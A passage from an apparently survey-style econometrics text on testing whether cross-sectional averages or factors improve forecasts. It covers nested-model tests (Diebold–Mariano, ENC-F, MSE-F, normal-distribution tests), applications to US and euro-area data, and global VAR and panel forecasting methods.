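The two models are nested, because setting the coefficients on the averages to zero in the larger model gives the smaller one. The null hypothesis is that the factors do not improve the forecast (α = 0). The theory below is for forecasts one period ahead.

### Why the usual comparison breaks down

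The usual way to compare two forecasts is the Diebold–Mariano test. It takes the difference between their squared errors at each date, averages these differences, divides the average by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

This works when the models are different. But if the null hypothesis is true, nested models are the same model when their coefficients are known, so both forecast errors equal the shock u and the difference in squared errors is zero at every date. As the sample grows, the average difference and its standard error both shrink towards zero, so the test statistic approaches 0/0.

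In a finite sample the two forecasts still differ, but only because the larger model estimates m useless coefficients. At date t, each of them adds about $\sigma_u^2/t$ to the expected squared error. Summed over all the forecasts, the larger model's expected loss is about

$$\sigma_u^2\, m\sum_{t=T_0}^{T-1}\frac1t \approx \sigma_u^2\, m\ln(T/T_0)$$

The Diebold–Mariano statistic is therefore centred near $-\tfrac12\sqrt{m\ln(T/T_0)}$ instead of zero. With eight averages and forecasts for the second half of the sample, the centre is about −1.2. A forecaster who uses normal critical values will find evidence for the factors too rarely. In one simulation in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020), the test rejected a true null hypothesis in only 0.8 per cent of samples.

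### ENC-F and MSE-F

Todd Clark and Michael McCracken developed two statistics that avoid the problem by dividing by the variance of the forecast errors, which does not shrink:

$$\text{MSE-F} = \frac{\sum_t(\hat u_{1,t+1}^2 - \hat u_{2,t+1}^2)}{\hat\sigma_u^2}, \qquad \text{ENC-F} = \frac{\sum_t\hat u_{1,t+1}(\hat u_{1,t+1} - \hat u_{2,t+1})}{\hat\sigma_u^2}$$

The sums run over the $P$ forecasts, and $\hat\sigma_u^2$ is the larger model's mean squared error. MSE-F is $P$ times the proportion by which the smaller model's mean squared error exceeds the larger model's. If the excess is 2 per cent and there are 300 forecasts, MSE-F is 6.

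ENC-F tests whether the smaller model's forecast encompasses the larger model's, meaning that a combination of the two would be no better than the smaller model's forecast alone. The best weight on the larger model's forecast is

$$\frac{\sum_t\hat u_{1,t+1}(\hat u_{1,t+1}-\hat u_{2,t+1})}{\sum_t(\hat u_{1,t+1}-\hat u_{2,t+1})^2}$$

The numerator is the same as in ENC-F, so ENC-F is positive whenever the factor forecast deserves some positive weight. Expanding the squares shows how the statistics are related:

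$$\text{MSE-F} = 2\,\text{ENC-F} - \frac{\sum_t(\hat u_{1,t+1}-\hat u_{2,t+1})^2}{\hat\sigma_u^2}$$

MSE-F is positive only if the best weight on the factor forecast, when it is combined with the benchmark, is above one half. A factor forecast can therefore contain useful information and still be less accurate on its own than the benchmark.

Neither statistic is normally distributed. In large samples under the null hypothesis, ENC-F has mean zero and variance $m\ln(T/T_0)$, while MSE-F has mean $-m\ln(T/T_0)$. The critical values depend on the number of added predictors and on where the forecasts start.

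### Why each redundant average counts as a factor

These results are for observed predictors. In *Tests of Equal Forecasting Accuracy for Nested Models with Estimated CCE Factors*, Stauskas and Westerlund showed that when averages replace the factors and m equals r, both statistics differ from those based on the true factors only by terms that vanish in large samples, whatever the relative size of N and T.

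If the number of averages, m, exceeds the number of factors, r, the difference does not vanish. Each redundant average changes the test statistic's distribution exactly as one more true factor would. The critical values therefore depend on m, which the forecaster knows, so the forecaster does not need to estimate r, which is hard to do.

The rotation described earlier turns the m averages into r noisy factors and m − r series of pure noise. Under the null hypothesis, the true factors and the noise series are all useless for prediction, so the regression contains m useless predictors. The small variance of the noise series makes no difference, because least squares gives the same forecast whatever units a predictor is measured in.

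Redundant averages make it harder to detect factors that matter. A real effect raises the centre of ENC-F by about $P\alpha'\Sigma_{f\cdot w}\alpha/\sigma_u^2$, where $\Sigma_{f\cdot w}$ is the covariance matrix of the part of the factors that the known predictors do not explain. This shift does not depend on the number of averages, m, but the spread of the statistic grows with m. For example, with one factor of unit variance, a coefficient of 0.1, shocks of unit variance and 364 forecasts from a sample of 721 months, the shift is 3.6. That is about 3.1 standard deviations of the null distribution with two averages, but 1.5 with eight.

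The standard deviation grows like $\sqrt m$, so each further average lowers the probability of detection by less. Going from one average to two raises the standard deviation by 41 per cent, and going from seven to eight raises it by 7 per cent. Stauskas and Westerlund reach the same conclusion, although their formula gives a lower bound on the probability of detection, not the probability itself. Their simulations also show only a modest loss. With too few averages, the critical values remain correct because the missing factors are irrelevant under the null hypothesis, but the test may miss a useful factor.

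Clark and McCracken's tables stop at four added predictors, so Stauskas and Westerlund simulated critical values for eight. This is easier than the literature suggests, at least for MSE-F. If the shocks have constant variance, its limiting distribution is that of

$$Z_1'Z_1 - Z_2'Z_2 - m\ln(T/T_0)$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ each contain m independent standard normal variables, and matching entries have a correlation of $\sqrt{T_0/T}$. A computer can draw thousands of these in a second.

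### Evidence from FRED-MD

Stauskas and Westerlund applied the tests to the July 2020 vintage of FRED-MD. After dropping five series with long gaps, they had 123 series in eight blocks, covering March 1960 to March 2020. They forecast industrial production, payroll employment and consumer prices one month ahead, with forecasts starting in 1970, 1990 or 2008. The benchmark regression contained a constant and the target's current value.

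They compared the eight block averages with two of those averages chosen by a statistical criterion, averages of estimated clusters, two principal components of the full panel, and the first principal component of each block, using either all eight components or a selected two. They estimated both the clusters and the number of factors using only data from before the first forecast.

The evidence that factors help was strongest with the given blocks and weakest with the clusters and the two components of the full panel. Averages and principal components performed about equally well within the given blocks, which suggests that the grouping mattered more than the equal weights. Keeping two block averages instead of eight barely changed the statistical significance. The evidence was overwhelming for industrial production and consumer prices and somewhat weaker for employment.

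The ENC-F results led to the same conclusion for all three starting dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate periods would be, because the two longer periods include the forecasts from 2008 onwards. The exercise also used one vintage of revised data, which forecasters in earlier decades did not have.

The MSE-F results changed with the starting date. Most values for industrial production and employment were positive and significant when forecasts began in 1970, but strongly negative when they began in 1990 or 2008. The table, calculated from the limiting distribution above, shows what to expect if the factors are useless.

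| First forecast | Months in first estimation | Forecasts | Mean of MSE-F, eight averages | Upper 5% critical value, eight averages | Upper 5% critical value, two averages | Lower 0.5% critical value, eight averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 117 | 604 | −14.5 | −6.1 | 0.6 | −29.1 |
| 1990 | 357 | 364 | −5.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 | −17.0 |
| 2008 | 573 | 148 | −1.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | −9.1 |

A moderately negative value is normal when the factors have no predictive power. With eight averages and forecasts from 1970, even a factor model with a mean squared error 1 per cent above the benchmark's would count as significant evidence for the factors, because useless averages would have raised the error by more. Stauskas and Westerlund's remark that critical values rise with the number of averages holds in the table for ENC-F, but for MSE-F only in the shortest forecast period.

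They attribute the strongly negative values to a change in the factors' effect on the target. They computed two-sided critical values because Clark and McCracken had already shown that such a break can push MSE-F towards minus infinity. Most of the negative values were significant at the 1 per cent level, and they count this as evidence in favour of the factor model.

A break in a factor's effect can make ENC-F positive and MSE-F negative. Suppose the effect of a single factor was $a$ in the estimation sample and is $b$ afterwards, but the forecaster keeps using $a$. Ignoring other errors, each forecast adds on average an amount proportional to $ab$ to ENC-F and one proportional to $a(2b-a)$ to MSE-F. The two statistics therefore have these signs if the effect keeps its sign but falls to less than half its earlier size.

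A negative MSE-F means that the factor model's forecasts were worse than the benchmark's. The negative values may be evidence that the factors affect the target, but I do not think they are a reason to forecast with the factor model. With eight averages, a value below the lower critical value means a mean squared error at least 5 per cent above the benchmark's for forecasts from 1990, and about 7 per cent above it for forecasts from 2008. Someone forecasting in those years would have done better to ignore the factors or give them a small weight.

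A fall in the volatility of the shocks could also lower MSE-F. If their variance fell in 1990 to a quarter of its earlier level while the averages stayed equally volatile, the mean of MSE-F with eight useless averages would be about −18 instead of −6. The effect would be smaller if the averages also became less volatile, as many US series did after the mid-1980s.

### Tests with a normal distribution

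Jean-Yves Pitarakis proposed tests that keep the normal distribution by averaging the two models' errors over partly different stretches of the forecast period. Morico and Stauskas extended four such tests to cross-sectional averages. Their encompassing test splits the forecasts into a first part A, containing a share μ of them, and a second part B:

$$s_1 = \frac{\sqrt P}{\hat\omega_1}\left[\text{mean}(\hat u_1^2) - \frac12\Big(\text{mean}_A(\hat u_1\hat u_2) + \text{mean}_B(\hat u_1\hat u_2)\Big)\right]$$

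If the factors are useless, both errors are close to the shock u, and the statistic is approximately

$$s_1 \approx \frac{\sqrt P}{\hat\omega_1}\Big(\frac12-\mu\Big)\Big[\text{mean}_B(u^2) - \text{mean}_A(u^2)\Big]$$

This compares the average squared shock in two separate periods. A central limit theorem applies to it, and the standard error is

$$\omega_1 = \phi\,\frac{1-2\mu}{2\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

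for μ below one half, where φ is the standard deviation of the squared shocks. With μ equal to one half the main term would disappear and the old problem would return, so the forecaster has to choose another value.

The other three are tests of forecast accuracy. One compares the benchmark's mean squared error over one stretch of the forecast period with the factor model's over a stretch of a different length. The other two average that statistic over a range of lengths, one by varying the benchmark's stretch and the other by varying the factor model's.

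Redundant averages drop out because their total effect on the sum of errors stays bounded as the number of forecasts grows. The new statistics divide this sum by $\sqrt P$, so the effect vanishes, while the variation in the squared shocks remains. ENC-F and MSE-F do not divide by $\sqrt P$, and under the null hypothesis they contain only the effect of useless predictors. Morico and Stauskas prove the result without any condition on the ratio of N to T.

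The new tests' normality comes with a loss of power. Their theory concerns factor effects of order $T^{-1/4}$, whereas ENC-F and MSE-F can detect effects of order $T^{-1/2}$. For $T = 800$ months, these orders are about 0.19 and 0.04, ignoring constants. In the simulation from *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, the Diebold–Mariano test detected the weakest effect in 85 per cent of samples, even though its critical value was too strict. Three settings of the new accuracy test detected it in 62 to 69 per cent.

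The new tests also allow some persistence in the predictors, whereas Stauskas and Westerlund require stationary data. Morico and Stauskas let each predictor depend on its own past with a coefficient of $1 - c/T^\tau$, where c is positive and τ is below 0.5. With T = 600 dates and c = 1, the coefficient is 0.92 for τ = 0.4 and 0.96 for τ = 0.49. In simulations, power fell only slightly as τ approached 0.5. Above 0.5, power dropped severely and the rate of false rejections was also wrong.

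When the predictors are persistent, the theory also requires the idiosyncratic errors to be uncorrelated over time, which is unrealistic for macroeconomic data. Simulations suggest that violating this condition does little harm. With strong serial correlation in the errors, the rate of false rejections hardly changed and power fell slightly.

### False rejections in short samples

The main simulations use one factor, three averages and a first estimation sample of a quarter of the data. The table gives results for the encompassing test at a nominal 5 per cent level, with 200 series per block in the first three rows and 500 in the last. The power columns show results for a factor effect that shrinks at the rate $T^{-1/4}$.

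| T | False rejections, μ = 0.3 | False rejections, μ = 0.45 | Calculated rate, μ = 0.45 | Power, μ = 0.3 | Power, μ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 25% | 26% | 37% | 70% |
| 100 | 5% | 19% | 20% | 36% | 80% |
| 200 | 5% | 14% | 14% | 39% | 87% |
| 500 | 4% | 9% | 9% | 38% | 94% |

The calculated rates account for variance that the theory omits. Estimating useless coefficients adds about $\sigma_u^4 m\ln(T/T_0)/P$ to the variance of $\sqrt P$ times the bracket in $s_1$. This term is negligible in the limit, but the statistic divides it by $\omega_1^2$, which is tiny when μ is close to one half. With 50 dates and μ = 0.45, the omitted variance is more than five times the variance in the normal approximation, so the statistic has a standard deviation of about 2.5 instead of 1.

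*New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings* (Margaritella and Stauskas, 2024) repeats Pitarakis's advice to choose μ close to one half, which reduces the standard error and makes a real effect easier to detect. But the smaller standard error also magnifies the ignored term, so part of the high power in the last column comes from the test rejecting too easily. Larger blocks do not solve the problem. With 50 dates and μ = 0.45, the false rejection rate is about 25 per cent whether a block has 10 series or 200.

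The number of averages also matters more than the limit theory implies. Morico and Stauskas observe that each extra block slightly raises the false rejection rate. With eight averages, 807 months and a first estimation sample of a quarter of the data, the same calculation gives a rate of about 12 per cent for μ = 0.45 and 5 per cent for μ = 0.3, so the lower value seems safer for FRED-MD.

The tests also have less power when large shocks are common, because the statistics use squared errors. With 200 series and 200 dates, power at μ = 0.45 fell from 87 per cent to 77 per cent with heavy-tailed shocks, and to 79 per cent when large shocks tended to cluster.

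### Evidence from the euro area

Morico and Stauskas then tested 14 targets with EA-MD-QD, using 118 series in 11 blocks from 2000 onwards. They converted the monthly series to quarterly ones, removed outliers and compared regressions with and without the averages. As in the FRED-MD study, the benchmark predicted each target from its own latest value. They set μ to 0.45. The table gives p-values for eight of the targets, which were made stationary by the usual transformations. Small p-values are evidence that the factors improve the forecast.

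| Target | Encompassing test | Accuracy test | Accuracy test, benchmark stretch varied | Accuracy test, factor-model stretch varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Industrial production | 0.006 | 0.221 | 0.159 | 0.962 |
| Consumer prices less energy and food | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Unemployment | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Wages and salaries | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.122 |
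| House prices | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.978 | 0.949 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.951 | 0.857 | 0.905 | 0.983 |
| Share prices | 0.929 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The encompassing test detects predictive value for seven of the 14 targets at the 10 per cent level. All four tests detect it for GDP, core consumer prices and unemployment, and three also detect it for wages. None detects it for share prices, the exchange rate or long-term interest rates, which Morico and Stauskas consider reassuring because financial markets should already reflect public information.

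The encompassing results are weaker than their p-values suggest. The sample has only about 100 quarters, and the larger regression has 11 averages. If the first forecast came a quarter of the way through the data, as in the simulations, the calculation above implies that a nominal 10 per cent test would wrongly find useless factors helpful about 35 per cent of the time, or for about five of 14 targets. Useless factors would produce a p-value below 0.001 about 18 per cent of the time.

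The accuracy tests have a different weakness in that they are sensitive to changes in the variance of the shocks. The basic version compares the benchmark's errors over the whole forecast period with the factor model's errors over the first 65 per cent of it. With the same starting point, the remaining 35 per cent would begin in about 2018 and include the pandemic and the inflation that followed, so only the benchmark's errors from those years count. With 75 forecasts, a doubling of the shock variance in that last 35 per cent would raise the statistic by about two standard errors even if the factors were useless. The theory rules this out by assuming constant variance. Screening for outliers should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

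The version that varies the factor model's stretch is less exposed to this problem, since it uses at least 80 per cent of that model's forecasts. It still shows predictive value for GDP, core consumer prices and unemployment, so these are the best-supported results. For most of the other targets its p-value is close to 1, which means the factor model forecast worse than the benchmark. Estimating 11 extra coefficients from a few dozen quarters could easily make the forecasts worse.

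Separate tests for Germany, France, Italy and Spain support some of the euro-area findings. The factors are significant on all four tests for wages in every country, and for GDP in every country except Spain, where they are significant on three. For unemployment, they are significant on all four tests only in France and Italy. For core consumer prices, the clearest success for the euro area as a whole, no country has significant results on all four tests.

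Morico and Stauskas repeated the exercise after undoing the first differences, which left many series highly persistent. All four tests were then significant only for core consumer prices. With 100 quarters and c equal to 1, the theory covers persistence coefficients only up to about 0.9. The levels of GDP and consumer prices are usually more persistent than that, so I give these results little weight.

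### Tests based on principal components

*Tests of Equal Accuracy for Nested Models With Estimated Factors* (Gonçalves, McCracken and Perron, 2017) had already studied ENC-F and MSE-F with factors estimated by principal components. It found that estimating the factors does not affect the statistics' distributions in large samples if the number of factors is known and $\sqrt T/N$ goes to zero. The corresponding result for averages does not require the second condition.

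Margaritella and Stauskas prove that the four normally distributed tests also work with principal components. They allow factors whose strength grows only like $N^a$, as long as $a$ is above one half and $\sqrt T/N^a$ goes to zero. The second condition can be hard to meet. With the 126 series and 807 months of FRED-MD, $\sqrt T/N^a$ is about 0.2 for strong factors ($a = 1$) but about 1.6 when $a$ is 0.6.

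They simulated 800 series over 500 dates, with three factors. The tests had less power when the factors were weaker, especially when the factors' effect on the target was small. The uncorrected accuracy tests could reject far too rarely, for much the same reason that MSE-F tends to be negative. Adding back the average squared difference between the two forecasts made a large difference, because it removes the penalty for estimating useless coefficients. Morico and Stauskas also use the corrected tests in their simulations.

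In these simulations, the preferred information criterion always selected the correct number of factors. The number is harder to determine in real data, and the choice between two and seven factors for FRED-MD could change the result of a test based on principal components. A test based on averages avoids that choice, but it can miss a factor whose loadings cancel within the blocks.

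## How are averages used to forecast many countries or units at once?

A forecaster with a panel of countries usually wants a forecast for each of them. In CCE estimation, the equation for country i contains its own regressors and the cross-sectional averages from the same date:

$$y_{i,t} = \beta_i' z_{i,t} + a_i\bar y_t + b_i'\bar z_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

This is fine for estimating $\beta_i$ from past data. But to forecast growth in 2027, we would need average growth across all countries in 2027, which is made up of the outcomes we are trying to forecast. The single-equation regression avoids this problem by pairing each outcome with averages from h periods earlier.

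Forecasters can deal with this in three ways. They can regress each country's outcome on lagged averages, forecast the averages with a separate model and insert those forecasts into each country's equation, or solve the equations for all countries jointly.

### Forecasting the average first

Chudik, Grossman and Pesaran (2014), in *A Multi-Country Approach to Forecasting Output Growth Using PMIs*, work out the theory for a model in which one factor moves growth everywhere. In a simple version, both the factor and each country's deviation from it are persistent:

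$$y_{i,t}-\gamma_i f_t = \phi_i(y_{i,t-1}-\gamma_i f_{t-1})+\varepsilon_{i,t}, \qquad f_t = \rho f_{t-1}+v_t$$

With many countries, average growth is close to $\bar\gamma f_t$, so $\bar y_t/\bar\gamma$ can replace the factor. Writing $c_i=\gamma_i/\bar\gamma$ for the country's relative loading gives two equations that contain only observable series and shocks:

$$y_{i,t} = \phi_i y_{i,t-1} + c_i\bar y_t - \phi_i c_i\bar y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_{i,t}, \qquad \bar y_t = \rho\bar y_{t-1}+\bar\gamma v_t$$

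For example, suppose a country has $c_i = 1.5$ and $\phi_i = 0.3$, and ρ is 0.8. Its latest growth is 2 points above its mean, and average growth is 1 point above its own mean. The second equation gives a forecast for average growth of 0.8 points above its mean next period. Inserting this into the first equation gives a forecast for the country of 0.3 × 2 + 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.35 points above its mean. Repeating both steps gives 1.0 for the period after that.

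Substituting one equation into the other gives the forecast for any horizon:

$$\hat y_{i,T+h|T} = \phi_i^h\,y_{i,T} + c_i(\rho^h-\phi_i^h)\,\bar y_T$$

One period ahead, the coefficients are 0.3 on the country's own growth and 0.75 on the average. A direct regression on lagged growth and the lagged average estimates these coefficients, so it gives the same forecast as the two-equation method if the model is right. If the model for the average is wrong, its errors carry over into every later step of the two-equation forecast, while the direct regression does not use that model.

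The formula also shows that a strong factor does not always improve the forecast. If ρ equals $\phi_i$, the coefficient on the average is zero at every horizon. Even if the factor accounts for most of the country's growth, the country's own latest growth already contains all the information useful for the forecast.

A good fit with same-date averages is therefore a poor guide to forecast accuracy. If the factor and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ have unit variance and $\bar\gamma$ is 1, the residual variance in the example is 1, but the forecast error variance is 1.81 because the forecast error also includes the factor's next shock.

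The factor may instead enter as a shock whose effects persist through each country's own dynamics. The average then depends on the factor's whole history, so the equations need several lags of the average. In their simulations, Chudik and colleagues set the number of lags to the cube root of the number of dates, rounded down, which gives four lags for 100 dates.

### Global vector autoregressions

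A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several series from their own and each other's past values. With 134 series, a VAR with a single lag has 134 slope coefficients in every equation, too many to estimate from 100 quarters of data. The global VAR, which Pesaran, Schuermann and Weiner introduced in 2004, replaces the individual foreign series with averages:

$$y_{i,t} = \Phi_i y_{i,t-1} + B_{i0}\,y^*_{i,t} + B_{i1}\,y^*_{i,t-1} + u_{i,t}$$

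Here $y_{i,t}$ is a list of country i's variables, such as output and inflation, and $y^*_{i,t}$ contains weighted averages of the same kinds of variables abroad. The weights are usually trade shares, so each country has its own foreign averages.

The researcher estimates each country's equations separately, treating the foreign averages as given. For forecasting, the averages have to come from the model itself. Each one is a known combination of the series in the other countries' equations, so $y^*_{i,t}=W_i y_t$, where $y_t$ stacks the variables of all countries. Moving the same-date terms to the left gives

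$$G_0 y_t = G_1 y_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y_t = G_0^{-1}G_1 y_{t-1} + G_0^{-1}u_t$$

Only past values remain on the right-hand side, so the forecaster can insert the latest data. Suppose there are two countries whose latest values are 2 and 1. Each country's forecast is half its latest value plus a multiple of the other country's forecast for the same date, 0.4 for the first country and 0.3 for the second. The forecasts must then satisfy $y_1 = 1 + 0.4y_2$ and $y_2 = 0.5 + 0.3y_1$, which gives about 1.36 and 0.91.

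Pesaran, Schuermann and Smith forecast 134 variables for 33 countries in *Forecasting Economic and Financial Variables with Global VARs* (working paper 2008, journal article 2009). They treated eight euro area countries as one economy, leaving 26 economies. They estimated 19 versions of the global VAR from ten different starting dates and averaged the 190 forecasts of each variable, because they expected structural breaks and did not know which version would do best.

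One study compared a global VAR's one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 2004 and 2005 with those of four simple benchmarks, two versions each of a random walk and a first-order autoregression. Across all countries, the global VAR was significantly better than three of the four for output and for share prices. For inflation, it did better than two benchmarks but worse than both random walks, though it no longer did worse than them when Latin America was left out. It did worse than the random walk for interest rates and was generally worse than the benchmarks for exchange rates.

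These tests are less conclusive than they seem. The evaluation covers only eight quarters, so Pesaran and colleagues pooled the forecast errors of all countries and treated them as independent. If the differences in squared errors had a correlation of just 0.1 between countries, the correct standard error for 26 economies would be almost twice the standard error they used. The benchmarks also omitted both the foreign averages and the other domestic variables, so the comparison cannot isolate how much the averages contributed.

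### When the joint solution breaks down

Chudik and colleagues found that a strong common factor can make $G_0$ singular, which is a more basic problem. If two regions are so large that noise is negligible, and their loadings on a single factor are 0.8 and 1, then the first region's equation is $y_1 = 0.8y_2$ and the second's is $y_2 = 1.25y_1$. These are the same equation, so infinitely many pairs of values satisfy both.

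The same thing happens with many countries and a common average. The relative loadings $c_i$ average to one because each is a loading divided by the mean loading. If we average all the country equations, $\bar y_t$ appears on both sides with a coefficient of one and cancels, so the equations don't determine the future path of the average.

Estimated coefficients rarely average to exactly one, so a computer will still produce a forecast. But if they average to 0.98, solving for the cross-sectional average means dividing by 0.02, which multiplies any error in the other terms by 50.

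They solve this by adding the missing equation, a separate model for the average, as in the two-equation example. The enlarged system always has a unique solution. If there may be several factors, the forecaster chooses an upper bound on their number, takes that many averages and fits a small VAR to them. Even if the bound is too high, the forecasts still converge to those of someone who knows the factors and coefficients. The proof requires the rank condition to hold and N and T to grow in proportion.

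The table compares simulated one-step forecasts from the plain global VAR and from the version augmented with the extra equation. Each cell gives their mean squared errors, in that order, relative to that of the best forecast with known factors and coefficients.

| Countries and dates | No factor | Factor added to each series | Factor enters as a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 1.35, 1.31 | 2.08, 1.31 | 1.67, 1.29 |
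| 30 and 500 | 1.02, 1.02 | 1.11, 1.03 | 1.05, 1.02 |
| 100 and 30 | 1.36, 1.34 | 483, 1.30 | 2.45, 1.29 |
| 100 and 100 | 1.08, 1.08 | 1.54, 1.08 | 1.24, 1.07 |
| 500 and 500 | 1.02, 1.02 | 2.12, 1.02 | 1.44, 1.02 |

The extra equation does not make forecasts worse when there is no factor. When there is a factor, adding countries makes the plain model's forecasts worse, because $G_0$ gets closer to being singular. The augmented model's accuracy depends almost entirely on the length of the history. The design is easy for averages, though, because there is a single factor and the loadings have a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.2 when the factor is added to each series.

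### Growth in 48 countries

Chudik and colleagues then forecast quarterly GDP growth in 48 countries that produce 92 per cent of world output. They added purchasing managers' indices (PMIs), monthly business surveys that appear well before the GDP figures. Manufacturing surveys were available for 30 countries and services surveys for ten. The data begin in 1999, and the forecasts cover 2006 to mid-2013.

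Countries publish GDP at different times, so the average across all of them isn't available until the last one reports. One solution in the paper is to predict the full average from its own previous value and from the current and previous averages of the countries that have already reported. This avoids estimating how the errors of all 48 countries are correlated. In simulations with 30 countries, 30 dates and weakly correlated errors, this method gave a relative mean squared error of 1.38, compared with about 1.5 for the versions that estimate those correlations.

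The plain global VAR forecast the real data badly. Its mean squared error for the current quarter was about four to six times that of a random walk, which repeats the latest growth rate. The augmented model's error was only 13 to 30 per cent of the plain model's, but beating such a poor model is little evidence of practical value.

The table gives mean squared errors as percentages of the random walk's, weighted by GDP and averaged over the three months of the quarter in which the forecast could be made. Each cell shows the result without the surveys, then with them.

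| Method | Current quarter | Next quarter | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 75, 64 | 64, 65 | 57, 63 |
| Augmented global VAR | 77, 62 | 65, 58 | 59, 57 |
| Autoregression with principal components | 84, 69 | 89, 84 | 75, 83 |

Without the surveys, the augmented model forecast slightly worse than an autoregression that ignored the rest of the world, so average growth abroad added nothing useful to a country's own past growth. Adding the surveys made the augmented model the best for the next quarter, with an error about 8 per cent below that of the autoregression.

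Even this gain may not come from the averages. The augmented results in the table use shrinkage, which pulls noisy coefficient estimates towards zero, but the autoregression does not. Chudik and colleagues also report three versions without shrinkage, and when their errors are divided by the random walk's, all three did worse than the plain autoregression one and two quarters ahead. With only 28 quarters in the first estimation sample, reducing the noise in the coefficients seems to have mattered more than adding information from abroad. Shrinkage also makes it hard to tell from the comparison with principal components which method estimates factors better.

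### Better slopes or better factors?

Common factors can improve a panel forecast by correcting the slopes on the observed regressors or by entering the forecast themselves. Correcting the slopes alone can make the forecast worse. Suppose that

$$y_{i,t+1} = z_{i,t} + f_t + u_{i,t+1}, \qquad z_{i,t} = f_t + v_{i,t}$$

and that $f_t$, $v_{i,t}$ and $u_{i,t+1}$ are independent with unit variance. A regression on $z_{i,t}$ alone gives a slope of 1.5 instead of 1, because the regressor also stands in for the missing factor.

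| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Biased slope of 1.5, no factor | 1.50 |
| Correct slope of 1, no factor | 2.00 |
| Correct slope, factor predicted from its previous value with persistence 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Correct slope, current factor known | 1.00 |

CCE removes this bias, but that helps a forecaster only if they can get the factor's value from another source. In this example, predicting the factor from its previous value is good enough only if the factor's persistence exceeds about 0.71.

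Akgun, Pirotte and Urga (2020), in *Forecasting Using Heterogeneous Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependence*, compared two ways of supplying the factors. In their model, each unit has its own slopes, and its outcome depends on regressors and factors from h periods earlier. The first approach estimates the slopes and extracts the factors from the residuals. Because the latest residuals reflect the factors of h periods ago, the forecaster still has to predict the factors up to the present. The second approach extracts the factors from auxiliary variables that are already available for the current period. Both approaches extract the factors by principal components. Cross-sectional averages are used only in the CCE estimates of the slopes.

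The next table gives root mean squared errors for individual CCE slopes, relative to those from separate least-squares regressions without factors. The factors have a persistence of 0.5, and the errors of neighbouring units are only slightly correlated.

| Units and dates | Moderate factors, from residuals | Moderate factors, from auxiliary variables | Strong factors, from residuals | Strong factors, from auxiliary variables |
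|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

Both approaches use the same slope estimates, so the large differences come from knowing the current factors. The choice of slope estimator mattered far less. With moderate factors and auxiliary variables, the five individual estimators, two based on averages and three on principal components, had relative errors of 0.72 to 0.79 in the smallest panels and 0.63 to 0.65 in the largest. The gain from the factors is probably smaller in practice, because the simulated auxiliary variables contain all the factors that matter and the forecaster knows how many there are. The gain was also smaller when neighbouring units had highly correlated errors, with a relative error of 0.88 in the smallest panels with moderate factors.

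Pooling the slopes usually did not help once the forecast included factors. With moderate factors from auxiliary variables, pooled CCE had a relative error of 0.75 in the smallest panels and 0.71 in the largest, both higher than with individual slopes. Pooled CCE was more accurate mainly in short panels with highly correlated neighbours and fairly similar slopes. *Forecasting with panel data* also finds that the advantage of panel methods over individual estimates depends on how much the coefficients differ between units and how well the model fits.

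Akgun and colleagues also forecast house price inflation one year ahead in 20 OECD countries, using quarterly data from 1995 to 2017. In their simplest model, individual CCE slopes with factors from auxiliary variables gave the lowest root mean squared error. The error was about 6 per cent higher when the factors came from the residuals, and about 9 per cent higher with the best method that used no factors. On these numbers, about two thirds of the gain came from using more current information about the factors. However, all the forecasts were for the last quarter of 2017, so a single surprise common to the countries could have determined the ranking.

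Newer panel methods avoid the timing problem by using factors dated before the outcome. In *Factor-Augmented Machine Learning Panel Regressions*, Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2026) predict next period's outcomes from factors extracted by principal components and from a large set of observed predictors. A penalty sets most of the predictors' coefficients to zero but leaves the factors in. All units share the same coefficients, so the regression can estimate them from all NT observations, whereas a global VAR estimates separate coefficients for each country from T dates. Their results are theoretical, and the fast convergence they prove requires common coefficients and many predictors from which to extract the factors. In simulations by Akgun and colleagues, imposing common slopes usually made forecasts worse when the true slopes differed.
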